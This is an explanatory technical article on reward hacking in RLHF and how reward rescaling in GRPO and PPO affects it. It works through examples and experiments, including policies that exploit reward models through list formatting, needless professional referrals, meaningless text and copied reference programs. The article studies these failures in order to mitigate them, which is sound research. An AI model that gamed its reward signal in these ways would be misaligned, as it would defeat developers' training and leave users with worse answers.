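# Reward normalisation and reward-model exploitation in group-relative policy optimisation

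## How a preference reward model trains a language model, and how it is exploited

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm for training language models. It samples several responses to one prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Where no program can check an answer, as with an essay or advice, the scores usually come from a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons to give each response a number meant to predict how much people would like it. GRPO rescales these numbers before using them, and engineers have since proposed many alternative rescalings. Reward models also make mistakes, and a language model trained against one can learn to produce responses that score well without being good. Researchers disagree about whether the choice of rescaling helps prevent this.

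In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good examples, then fit the reward model, and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores higher. In this last stage, the language model is called the policy because it assigns a probability to every response it could give.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

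Annotators see a prompt with two responses and pick the one they like better. To turn many such choices into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give its standard form. If two responses to the same prompt have scores r₁ and r₂, then

P(first preferred to second) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

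where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores mean an even chance. A gap of 1 means that about 73 per cent of choices should go to the higher-scoring response, a gap of 2 means about 88 per cent, and a gap of 5.8 means 99.7 per cent. Training adjusts the network to minimise −log σ(r_winner − r_loser), averaged over all the pairs, which is the same as making the recorded choices as probable as possible.

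The trained reward model is useful but far from exact. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, reports that its reward models predicted 72.4 per cent of the choices of the annotators who had supplied their training data, and 69.6 per cent of the choices of other annotators. The annotators agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time, so some of the shortfall comes from disagreement between people, which a better network would not remove.

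Only the difference r₁ − r₂ enters the formula, so adding 100 to the score of every response to a given prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the training loss. Rafailov and colleagues therefore treat two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only by a function f(x) of the prompt x. They show that equivalent functions imply the same preferences and, in the usual training problem with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the same best policy. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) relies on the same invariance in its proofs. The comparisons thus determine score differences within a prompt but leave each prompt's zero point arbitrary, so a score of 3 for a poem and a score of 3 for a tax question need not mean the same thing. The InstructGPT team added one constant to all scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero,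 but a single constant cannot align the separate zero points of thousands of prompts.

The comparisons also determine large score gaps much less precisely than small ones. The loss on a pair is about 0.018 when the preferred response leads by 4 and about 0.0003 when it leads by 8. Widening the lead from 4 to 8 therefore barely reduces the loss, but an algorithm that trains on the raw scores will treat the second lead as twice the first.

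### One step of GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced GRPO. The usual algorithm until then, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needs another network to estimate the expected score at each point in a response. That network is typically about as large as the policy and uses a lot of memory. GRPO removes it and instead compares each response's score with the average score of a group of responses.

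A step begins with sampling. For each prompt the current policy writes G responses, which form the group; G was 64 in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 in the first reinforcement-learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a later reasoning model from the same company. The reward model then scores each response, and the algorithm turns the scores into advantages. An advantage is a signed number that determines whether the update makes a response more or less likely, and how strongly. GRPO's original rule, group standardisation, is

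Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Subtracting the group mean also removes the arbitrary zero point, since any offset shared by all responses to the prompt cancels. *DeepSeekMath* similarly argues that GRPO suits reward models because they are trained on comparisons between responses to the same question, and GRPO uses their scores to make the same kind of comparison.

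Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response receives that response's advantage. For each token the algorithm forms the ratio ρ between its probability under the policy being updated and its probability under the policy that wrote the sample, and it maximises

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ),

averaged over the tokens of each response and over the group. The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. When A is positive, the update gains by raising the token's probability, but only until ρ reaches 1 + ε; when A is negative, it gains by lowering the probability, until ρ reaches 1 − ε. Beyond those points the objective is flat and the token stops contributing. How much this matters depends on the settings. *DeepSeekMath* made a single update per batch, so ρ was still 1 when the update happened and the clip had no work to do. *DeepSeek-R1* set ε to 10, which in this formula lets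 a token's probability grow elevenfold before the clip takes hold. Either way the clip limits the distance that one batch can move the policy and has no influence on the direction.

The last part of GRPO is a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another and is zero when the two agree. GRPO subtracts from its objective β times an estimate of the divergence between the policy and a reference model, usually the fine-tuned model from which training started. For a single token, the estimate is q − log q − 1, where q is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. The estimate is zero when q = 1 and positive otherwise. *DeepSeekMath* used β = 0.04 and *DeepSeek-R1* used β = 0.001. GRPO keeps the penalty out of the reward, where RLHF practitioners put it when they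 run PPO, so that the advantages compare only scores.

According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty is meant to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) drops the penalty for mathematics because a rule that checks the final answer does not become less reliable as the policy drifts, the way a learned reward model can.

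### What exploitation is

The proxy reward is the score that training maximises. Researchers check it against the gold reward, a better measure of quality that comes from human judgement or from a stronger model used in place of people. Reward-model exploitation happens when training raises the proxy reward through the reward model's errors while the gold reward stalls or falls. Many papers call this reward hacking, and others call it overoptimisation.

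Its usual signature is a pair of curves that part company. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured them in an experiment that later work has often copied. Human labels cost too much for the number of measurements they wanted, so they appointed a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard and had it label 100,000 pairs of responses. On those labels they trained smaller proxies, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then they trained a policy against each proxy with PPO. The proxy reward went on climbing. The gold reward climbed with it at first, reached a peak, and came down. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the formula

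gold reward = d (a − b log d)

fitted the curves well, a and b being constants of the particular proxy. On this formula the gold reward peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and is back at its starting level once d is about 2.7 times as large. Larger proxies and more comparison data gave better gold scores.

In a recent follow-up, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much more data helps, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence allowed to the policy. Under their theory, K should grow in step with log M, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 additional units of divergence. Their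 experiments selected or reweighted responses and did not run GRPO, so the law describes the gain a proxy can support and does not compare training algorithms.

Developers of large systems have also met this problem with GRPO. The second reinforcement-learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1* ran for 1,700 steps but used preference-based rewards only in the last 400, because the team had found that more steps with that signal "may lead to reward hacking". The team used this form of early stopping even though the run already used group standardisation.

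The curves describe what training did in a particular run. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked instead when such a thing is possible at all. Write J(π) for the average proxy reward that a policy π earns and J\*(π) for its average true reward. The two rewards form a hackable pair, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

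J(π) < J(π′) and J\*(π) > J\*(π′).

This means that some change of policy increases the proxy reward but decreases the true reward. In one of their examples, a cleaning robot's owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 3, but the robot's reward counts every room as 1. Cleaning the attic and bedroom therefore earns a higher proxy reward than cleaning the kitchen (2 versus 1), but a lower true reward (2.5 versus 3).

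Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. No reward model fitted to real comparisons will meet that standard. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that this definition is too restrictive because it counts nearly every proxy as hackable, and calls for a threshold of true reward below which hacking has occurred. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the resulting definition, in which a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the reference policy is hacked if the policy with the highest proxy reward earns less true reward than the reference policy. The threshold seems better for deciding whether to call a run hacked, since engineers want to know whether it did harm. But the stricter definition identifies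 what any repair would have to change, which is how the proxy ranks policies that the true reward ranks in the opposite order.

### Order errors and magnitude errors

A reward model can score a group of responses incorrectly in two ways. In an order error, it gives a worse response a higher score than a better one. In a magnitude error, it ranks the responses correctly but makes the gap between scores too large or too small.

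Errors in magnitude can make a proxy reward and a gold reward a hackable pair even when the proxy ranks every response correctly. Suppose three responses have gold rewards of 0, 2 and 3, and the proxy gives them 0, 1 and 3. A policy that always gives the middle response earns 2 in gold reward and 1 in proxy reward. A policy that gives the worst response half the time and the best the other half earns 1.5 on both. Moving from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the gold reward. Developers commonly measure a reward model's accuracy by testing whether it picks the better of two responses, and that test would not detect this problem.

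Random error alone need not turn the gold curve downwards. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy that equals the gold reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. The expected gold reward then rises with the proxy at a constant rate, equal to the gold reward's variance divided by the sum of the two variances. If the variances are equal, a response that scores 2 above average on the proxy has a gold reward that is, on average, 1 above average. The proxy will put some pairs of responses in the wrong order, and training will partly select for favourable noise, but a higher proxy score still predicts a higher gold reward. Because the gold rewards they observed fell, they concluded that the noise must violate these assumptions or that something besides noise was involved. A reward model that systematically overrates some kind of response would be consistent with that conclusion.

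### An example group

Suppose the policy answers one prompt eight times and the reward model scores the answers 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 and 8.0. The first seven are honest attempts with fair scores. The eighth is an exploit, a bad response with some feature that the reward model overrates. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, its lead of 5.8 over the best honest answer implies that people would prefer the exploit about 330 times as often as they would prefer that answer.

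The eight scores add up to 19.2, so the mean is 2.4. The squared distances from the mean add up to 36.96, and dividing by 8 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 2.15. (*DeepSeekMath* does not specify whether to divide by 8 or 7. Dividing by 7 gives a standard deviation of 2.30 and a standardised advantage of 2.44 for the exploit.) Three rules give the following advantages.

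| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 8.0 |
| Group standardisation | −0.65 | −0.56 | −0.47 | −0.37 | −0.28 | −0.19 | −0.09 | +2.61 |
| Mean-centred | −1.4 | −1.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 | +5.6 |
| Leave-one-out | −1.60 | −1.37 | −1.14 | −0.91 | −0.69 | −0.46 | −0.23 | +6.40 |

The mean-centred advantage is the reward minus the group mean, without dividing by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposed it as part of a variant called Dr. GRPO, arguing that this division gives some prompts too much weight. Within this group, the two rules differ only by a factor of 2.15, so they weight the eight responses in the same proportions.

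The leave-one-out rule, known as RLOO, compares each response with the mean of the others. For the exploit that mean is 11.2 / 7 = 1.6, hence 6.4. The rule looks like a different idea but is the mean-centred one in another unit. Write r̄ for the mean of the whole group. The other G − 1 rewards add up to Gr̄ − rᵢ, and therefore

rᵢ − (Gr̄ − rᵢ) / (G − 1) = G / (G − 1) × (rᵢ − r̄).

With eight responses, the factor is 8/7, and 5.6 × 8/7 = 6.4. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) gives the same derivation and adds that the learning rate absorbs a constant factor like this. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes what to expect from RLOO as "slightly cleaner, not different in kind".

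The signs of the advantages matter more than their sizes. All seven honest responses, including the best, have negative advantages under every rule in the table. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that, considering only a response's own term in the update, the sign of its advantage determines whether its probability rises or falls. They also assume that reward hacking often results from wrong signs. In the example, if the gold reward agreed with the proxy about the honest responses and gave the exploit 0.5, the mean would be about 1.46, the exploit would have a negative advantage, and the four best honest responses would have positive ones. Measured against that gold reward, the reward model's error on the exploit alone gives five of the eight advantages the wrong sign.

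A magnitude error does similar damage. Suppose the eighth response is good, with a true reward of 2.4, but the proxy scores it 8.0. The proxy then ranks the group correctly. With the true rewards, the mean would be 1.7 and responses 5, 6 and 7 would have positive advantages. They still get negative ones because the inflated score raises the mean above their rewards.

### The dispute over rescaling

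*Kevin* (2025), which describes training a model to write fast programs for graphics processors, attributes part of a reward-exploitation problem to normalisation. In early experiments, a small model often copied the reference program it was supposed to replace. When it failed to write a correct program of its own, these copies were probably the only responses in the group to earn any reward, and the developers believe the normalised advantage then reinforced them disproportionately. They switched to a stronger base model and, when it found other shortcuts, tightened the checks that awarded the reward. They report no run without normalisation to test their explanation, and their rewards came from program checks, not a preference model.

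*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) compares standardised and mean-centred advantages more cleanly, using a small mathematical model in which a policy chooses among three actions and receives the sum of two rewards. With either kind of advantage, the policy ends up choosing the action that earns the easier reward at the expense of the main task. This failure comes from how the rewards add up, so the result applies to preference models only by analogy.

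Some argue that rescaling rewards is a defence because it limits the effect of an exploit's high score. An answer that scores 8.0 among answers that score about 2 dominates the update, and dividing the excess, bounding it or replacing it with a rank reduces the gain from the reward model's mistake. Others argue that rescaling only steadies training, because the exploit still has the highest score in its group and still gets a positive advantage, and nobody can tell from the eight scores alone that the 8.0 is wrong.

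## Bounding and rescaling the reward before training on it

A developer can distrust the 8.0 without reading the response. Reward-model training constrains large score differences only weakly, so there is little evidence for the size of the gap between a 2 and an 8. Policy training also favours responses that score high, whether they are good or the reward model overrates them. If good responses rarely score above 3, most of the responses that reach 8 will be overrated. One remedy is to train on a function of the score that rises steeply over the ordinary range and then flattens out (saturates), so that the policy gains almost nothing by moving from a high score to an extreme one.

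### The log-sigmoid transform

In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) derived a function for transforming the reward from a statement of training's goal. They started from the fact that any increasing function of the scores preserves the reward model's ranking, so the ranking is no reason to prefer training on the raw scores.

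Their derivation calls a response good if people would prefer it to some reference response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry formula the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference's score. The goal is a policy that keeps the starting policy's habits but favours good responses:

new probability ∝ starting probability × P(good)^(1/β).

Ordinary RLHF maximises the average of some training reward u minus β times the KL divergence, and the exact solution to that problem is

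new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(u / β).

The two expressions agree when u is the logarithm of P(good), which gives the log-sigmoid transform:

u = log σ(r − r_ref).

Subtracting the reference score is essential because each prompt's zero point is arbitrary. A curved function applied to raw scores would therefore flatten early for one prompt and late for another.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect of saturation by comparing a response that beats the reference 99 per cent of the time with one that beats it 99.9 per cent of the time. The second response's raw score is 2.3 higher, so with β = 1 the ideal policy raises its probability relative to the first by a factor of 10. With the log-sigmoid, the factor is 1.01. People would hardly notice the difference between the two responses, and the reward model probably cannot measure it. Far below the reference, the log-sigmoid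 is almost a straight line, so a poor response gains as much from improving as it did with raw scores.

The reference score therefore marks the point at which a response counts as good enough. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting model and set the reference score to an estimate of the 85th percentile of those responses' scores. For harmlessness, they based it on variants of a stock refusal.

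They fitted reward models with 220 million parameters to Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, then trained a small PaLM 2 model against them using PPO with several strengths of KL penalty. The results were evaluated by a prompted PaLM 2 and by a larger reward model that was not used to train the policy. Under both evaluations, the transformed reward gave higher win rates at every distance from the starting policy. The prompted PaLM 2's results are the more useful evidence, because the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones and may share their errors.

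They also counted how often the policies used two known shortcuts. Policies trained on raw helpfulness scores drifted towards formatting answers as lists, and those trained on raw harmlessness scores drifted towards telling the user to see a doctor, lawyer or therapist. Both were much rarer in policies trained on the transformed reward.

Neither part of the transform improved performance alone. Subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid left performance unchanged, as the theory predicts, because subtracting a constant for each prompt does not change the best policy. Applying the log-sigmoid without the reference did worse than using raw scores. Later work has applied the idea of diminishing returns in other forms. For instance, *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) bases its transform on utility theory from economics.

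### Preference as Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, proposed the best-known bounded transform, Preference as Reward (PAR), and have since expanded the paper with more models and algorithms. PAR samples M reference responses to the prompt from the starting model, scores them, and trains the policy on

r_PAR = (1/M) × [σ(r − r_ref,1) + … + σ(r − r_ref,M)].

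Each term is the Bradley-Terry probability that the new response would beat one of the references, so the average is the reward model's estimate of how often the response would win against the starting model. Training on raw scores rewards a policy for winning by a wider margin as well as for winning more often, whereas PAR rewards a wider margin only to the extent that it makes a win more likely.

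Fu and colleagues chose this function because they hold that the training reward should be bounded, and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off gradually. The sigmoid meets both conditions. The policy begins as a copy of the starting model, so its early responses score about the same as the references, and r − r_ref is near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest, with a slope of 1/4. The slope falls to a tenth of that when a response scores about 3.6 above its reference, and it keeps shrinking towards zero as the gap grows.

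PAR and the log-sigmoid behave almost identically far above the reference but very differently far below it. If a response's chance of beating the reference rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the log-sigmoid reward and the raw score both rise by 2.3, while the PAR reward rises by 0.009. PAR thus gives the policy little incentive to turn a very bad response into a merely bad one. This matters little when the policy starts level with its references, but it could matter on prompts where training has already gone wrong.

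The example group uses a single reference with a score of 1.6, the middle of the honest range. The log-sigmoid row uses the same reference for comparison.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 8.0 |
| Log-sigmoid | −1.04 | −0.91 | −0.80 | −0.69 | −0.60 | −0.51 | −0.44 | −0.00 |
| Sigmoid (PAR) | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
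| Sigmoid, mean-centred | −0.21 | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.06 | −0.01 | +0.04 | +0.08 | +0.44 |

The exploit's lead over the best honest response shrinks from 5.8 to about 0.35. The honest responses also move closer together, but by less, so the exploit's lead falls from nearly five times their full spread to about 1.2 times. Because the exploit now raises the group mean less, the two best honest responses get positive advantages instead of the negative ones they had on raw scores. The exploit still has the highest reward and by far the largest advantage, and GRPO would then divide the last row by the group's standard deviation, which widens the gaps again.

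### The main comparison

Fu and colleagues compared PAR with other treatments of the reward by training Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, with PPO. They used UltraFeedback, a public set of preference comparisons, which had about 33,000 training examples after filtering. The reward model picked the preferred response in about 70 per cent of test pairs, and PAR used ten references per prompt. After one pass through the data, they tested each policy on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, using DeepSeek-V3 to compare its answers with the starting model's. The win rates below include the benchmark's correction for answer length. A policy equal to the starting model would score 50 per cent.

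| Treatment | Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unshaped | r | 0.1% |
| Running standardisation | (r − μ) / s | 0.03% |
| Clipping | r, held between μ − s and μ + s | 0% |
| Log-sigmoid | log σ(r − 85th percentile of references) | 47.6% |
| Averaged reward models | r from a network that averages the weights of five | 60.7% |
| Min-max scaling | (r − min) / (max − min) | 67.0% |
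| PAR | average of σ(r − r_ref) | 70.8% |

Here μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of the scores seen in training, and min and max are the running extremes.

A win rate near zero means that training ruined the model. The paper prints some responses from PPO without reward shaping. One policy, asked to outline a presentation on chip design in aerospace, strung technical and cosmic vocabulary into meaningless sentences. Another, asked to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas, wrote at length about the Caribbean and never made the comparison.

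The unshaped run's win rate rose at first, then fell once the average proxy reward passed roughly 6. Win rates in the runs with running standardisation, clipping and the log-sigmoid began to fall at about the same reward. The policies trained with PAR and min-max scaling never reached that reward. Since the benchmark tested each policy at the end of the run, the gap between 0.1 and 70.8 per cent measures how well each treatment preserves the win rate over a fixed amount of training, not how good a model it can produce if the developer stops at the right moment.

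The benchmark may also slightly favour PAR. PAR trains the policy to win comparisons against the starting model, and the benchmark counted such wins, although with a different judge. A score that reflected the size of each improvement might have narrowed the gap between PAR and the other methods.

The log-sigmoid's poor performance is surprising given the results of Wang and colleagues and the example group, where it compresses the exploit at least as well as PAR does. Its reference may have contributed, since the run used the 85th percentile and the reward therefore flattened at higher scores than PAR's. The log-sigmoid also has no lower bound, so a few terrible responses can produce large negative rewards, which may have contributed too. The experiments also differed in that Wang and colleagues tried many strengths of KL penalty, and the stronger ones may have kept the policy too close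 to its starting point to be ruined.

### Why clipping failed and min-max scaling worked

The results suggest that boundedness is not what matters. Clipping bounds the reward tightly, keeping it within one standard deviation of the mean at any moment, yet the clipped run ended at 0 per cent. The run with min-max scaling, which does not flatten any part of the reward range, ended at 67 per cent.

Clipping has a weakness, which is that the bound moves with the policy's scores. Suppose scores early in training average 1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.4. The ceiling, one standard deviation above the running mean, is then 2.0, so an exploit that scores 8.0 gets no more reward than a legitimate response that scores 2.0. But the ceiling rises as the policy's scores improve. Once scores average 6 with a standard deviation of 1, the ceiling is 7, and the policy has received full reward for each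 increase along the way. Running standardisation has the same weakness, since a response one standard deviation above the current mean always gets a reward of 1, however high the mean has risen.

Fu and colleagues also tested fixed ceilings, replacing the reward with the smaller of r and a constant such as 5. These did reduce exploitation, and lower ceilings reduced it more. The results support using a bound that is fixed relative to the starting model. PAR has such a bound because its reference rewards come from the starting model and never change.

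Any protection from min-max scaling is harder to explain, because the scaling is linear and so preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between scores in a group. Applied to the example group alone, it would give the exploit 1 and the best honest response 0.17, a lead of 0.83. Any protection must therefore come from the size of the reward relative to something else in the training objective, most likely the KL penalty.

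In this PPO set-up the penalty is part of the reward, with a coefficient of 0.005. If scores range over 20 points, min-max scaling divides the reward-model score by 20 but does not change the penalty. This has the same effect on the balance between them as keeping the raw scores and raising the coefficient to 0.1. The smaller reward need not slow learning, because the implementation rescales the advantages in each batch before updating the policy. Running standardisation divides by the standard deviation, which is much smaller than the full range, and clipping does not divide at all, so neither changes the balance as much.

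This explanation is an inference from the formulas, but one experiment is relevant to it. When Fu and colleagues kept the raw reward and raised the KL coefficient to 0.1, exploitation fell and the win rate rose. PAR also strengthens the KL penalty relative to the reward, and this effect grows as a response's lead increases. PAR's slope is 1/4 at the start, so a coefficient of 0.005 acts like 0.02 on raw scores. For a response that leads by 3.6, it acts like 0.2. However, PAR had a higher win rate than the run with the stronger penalty at a similar proxy reward, so a stronger penalty does not explain all of its advantage.

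When the researchers extended the three best runs to a second pass through the data, the win rates of min-max scaling and of the averaged reward models fell, while PAR's stayed high. Min-max scaling is linear, so a higher score always earns a higher reward, and the method therefore probably delays the problem without preventing it.

The position of the steep part of the curve also matters. Fu and colleagues tried a steeper sigmoid shifted to the right, σ(3(z − 3)) with z = r − r_ref. It has a fixed bound, but it is almost flat at the start and steepest at z = 3, so the incentive to raise the score is largest where the reward model already predicts a 95 per cent chance of beating the reference. The policy trained on it improved slowly and then began to exploit the reward model.

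The paper's calibration test gives the most direct evidence that those scores deserve less trust. It compared the predicted probability of beating a reference with the win rate that DeepSeek-V3 awarded. The win rate rose with the predicted probability up to about 0.8, but beyond that, higher predictions no longer reliably meant more wins. A prediction of 0.8 corresponds to a lead of only 1.4 over the reference. At that point PAR's slope is still 0.16, almost two thirds of its maximum, so the standard sigmoid keeps increasing the reward well into the unreliable region. The paper leaves open how quickly the reward should rise and saturate.

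A prompt does not need many references. Runs with one reference per prompt followed nearly the same curves as runs with ten, but runs that applied a sigmoid to the raw score, without any reference, did much worse. Wang and colleagues got a similar result when they left out the reference.

### The critic

Fu and colleagues attribute much of PAR's benefit to its effect on the critic, the extra network PPO uses to estimate expected scores. The critic minimises squared error, so a few very large rewards can dominate its training. A poor critic produces erratic advantages, and the policy takes steps that are too large. In their runs, the critic's loss was lower and steadier with PAR than with the unshaped reward.

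They support this with a theorem about the return, the discounted sum of rewards from a given token to the end of the response. If the KL coefficient is small enough, every per-token reward lies between −1 and 1. With a discount factor γ below 1, the size of the return is then at most

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ).

A quantity confined to an interval of width w has variance at most w²/4. The return here lies in an interval of width 2/(1 − γ), so its variance is at most 1/(1 − γ)².

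The theorem is correct but very loose. With the discount factor used in the experiments, 0.999, its upper bound on the variance is one million. A simpler argument gives a much tighter bound. The PAR reward arrives only once, at the last token, and lies between 0 and 1, so by itself it contributes a variance of at most 1/4. The same bound holds for any other transform into that range, so bounded variance is not a reason to choose the sigmoid.

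The paper's 2025 version also claimed that the sigmoid minimises the variance of the policy update among all smooth increasing functions with values between 0 and 1. That cannot be right as stated, because the sigmoid multiplied by one half is also such a function and gives a quarter of the variance.

GRPO has no critic. If a steadier critic accounts for most of PAR's benefit, PAR should help GRPO less than it helps PPO.

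### Other models and algorithms

The second set of experiments lets us check this. Fu and colleagues trained four base models on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's comparisons, about 43,000 examples, with GPT-5-nano as the judge. Besides PPO and GRPO, they ran advantage actor-critic (A2C), an older method that has a critic but doesn't clip probability ratios as PPO does. They also ran direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the preference pairs without a reward model, so there is no reward to reshape. The win rates in the table are the fraction of comparisons each policy won against its own starting model.

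| Base model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Unshaped declines after about 10,000 steps; PAR keeps improving | Unshaped falls to 0.40; PAR holds near 0.74 | Both stable, with slight late exploitation |
| Gemma2-9B | Unshaped falls to zero; PAR stable | Unshaped falls from about 0.5 to zero; PAR improves modestly | Both decline slightly late in the run |
| Llama3.1-8B | Unshaped collapses; PAR stays above 0.6 | Both stable | Unshaped falls from 0.68 to 0.52; PAR ends near 0.62 |
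| Qwen3-4B-Base | Both improve gradually | Both stable, with little gain | Both improve; unshaped ends at 0.84, PAR at 0.81 |

Several of the worst unshaped runs first exploited the reward model and then broke down. With A2C on Gemma2-2B, the proxy reward rose from about 4.5 to 5.5 between steps 15,000 and 17,000 while the win rate fell, which is exploitation. Over the next 4,000 steps, the proxy reward dropped to about 1.7. A policy that exploits a reward model does not lose proxy reward, so this later stage was a breakdown of training. Unshaped PPO broke down in the same way on Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B. PAR prevented all of these collapses, which accounts for its most dramatic results.

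No GRPO run collapsed, with or without PAR. Exploitation still occurred, and PAR's results against it were mixed. On Llama3.1-8B without PAR, the proxy reward rose from about step 1,700 to step 4,200 while the win rate fell 16 points. PAR showed the same divergence but preserved about 10 of those points. It made little visible difference on the two Gemma models, and on Qwen3-4B-Base the run without PAR finished slightly ahead. Fu and colleagues accordingly claim PAR's benefits for several base models and for algorithms with a critic.

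The comparison between algorithms does not isolate the critic's effect, because the researchers chose learning rates and training lengths separately for each combination of model and algorithm. The GRPO runs may therefore have put less pressure on the reward model. GRPO also standardises the shaped rewards within each group, which could weaken PAR for reasons unrelated to the critic. The results still match what the critic explanation predicts. Whether or not that explanation is right, most of the evidence for PAR comes from a setting with a failure that did not appear under GRPO, which limits its relevance to developers who use GRPO.

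Since an AI judge, GPT-5-nano, supplied all these win rates, two authors checked it by comparing 200 pairs of responses themselves. The pairs came from checkpoints throughout the Gemma2-2B run with PPO and PAR. One author preferred the trained policy in 70.0 per cent of pairs and the other in 71.5 per cent, against 68.5 per cent for the judge. The judge agreed with each author nearly as often as they agreed with each other, on about 75 per cent of pairs against 78 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.53 between the two authors and 0.45 between each of them and the judge. But all 200 pairs came from a run with PAR, so the check does not establish how well the judge recognises the output of a policy that has exploited its reward model.

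Fu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that PAR only slightly improves the win rate of each run's best checkpoint. Its main advantage, they say, is that the win rate stays high for longer, so the choice of stopping point matters less. The proxy reward also levels off during that period, and developers can use this as a signal to stop even when they cannot run outside evaluations often.

On these dialogue data, DPO was often at least as good as PAR. In the GRPO comparisons, DPO ended at about 0.74 on Llama3.1-8B, well above PAR's 0.62. It also finished first on Gemma2-9B, but was slightly behind on Gemma2-2B.

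## Dividing by the group's spread: stable updates and their side effects

GRPO standardises rewards within each group, even if a developer has already transformed them. Subtracting the group mean is uncontroversial because it makes updates less noisy without changing the goal of training. Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes that goal, and researchers disagree about whether the benefits justify the change.

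### What the division stabilises

Multiplying a reward model's scores by ten also multiplies mean-centred advantages by ten, but it leaves standardised advantages unchanged. Adam, the optimiser most developers use, already removes most of the effect of scaling every update by a constant. But GRPO keeps its KL penalty outside the advantages, so larger advantages make the penalty relatively weaker. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives a KL coefficient β roughly the same effect from one reward model to the next.

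The division also evens out the influence of different prompts. In any group whose scores are not all equal, the squared advantages add up to G. Suppose the example group shares a batch with a second prompt, whose eight honest answers score from 1.0 to 2.4 in steps of 0.2. With mean-centred advantages, the squares add up to 36.96 for the example group and 1.68 for the other, a ratio of 22 to 1. With group standardisation, both sums are 8.

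Dividing by the group's spread limits how much an exploit can gain from an extreme score. No standardised advantage can exceed √(G − 1), which is 2.65 in a group of eight. The exploit's score of 8 gives it an advantage of 2.61. A score of 800 would raise that only to 2.65, and a score of 4 would lower it only to 2.39. This limit protects the updates from other prompts, but not the other responses in the exploit's own group.

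### The arcsine objective and the difficulty bias

The effect on the goal of training is easiest to see when a program marks each response right (1) or wrong (0). Let p be the probability that the policy answers a particular prompt correctly. Mean-centred advantages move the policy, on average, along ∇p, the direction in which p rises fastest. In a large group the standard deviation of the marks is close to √(p(1 − p)), so the division turns the average update into

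∇p / √(p(1 − p)).

This is the gradient of a different function of p, one whose derivative is 1/√(p(1 − p)). The function is 2·arcsin(√p), as the chain rule confirms:

d/dp [2·arcsin(√p)] = 2 × 1/√(1 − p) × 1/(2√p) = 1/√(p(1 − p)).

GRPO therefore maximises the average of 2·arcsin(√p) over the prompts, whereas the mean-centred rule maximises the average success rate. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) credits this result to Thrampoulidis and colleagues and extends it to groups of practical size.

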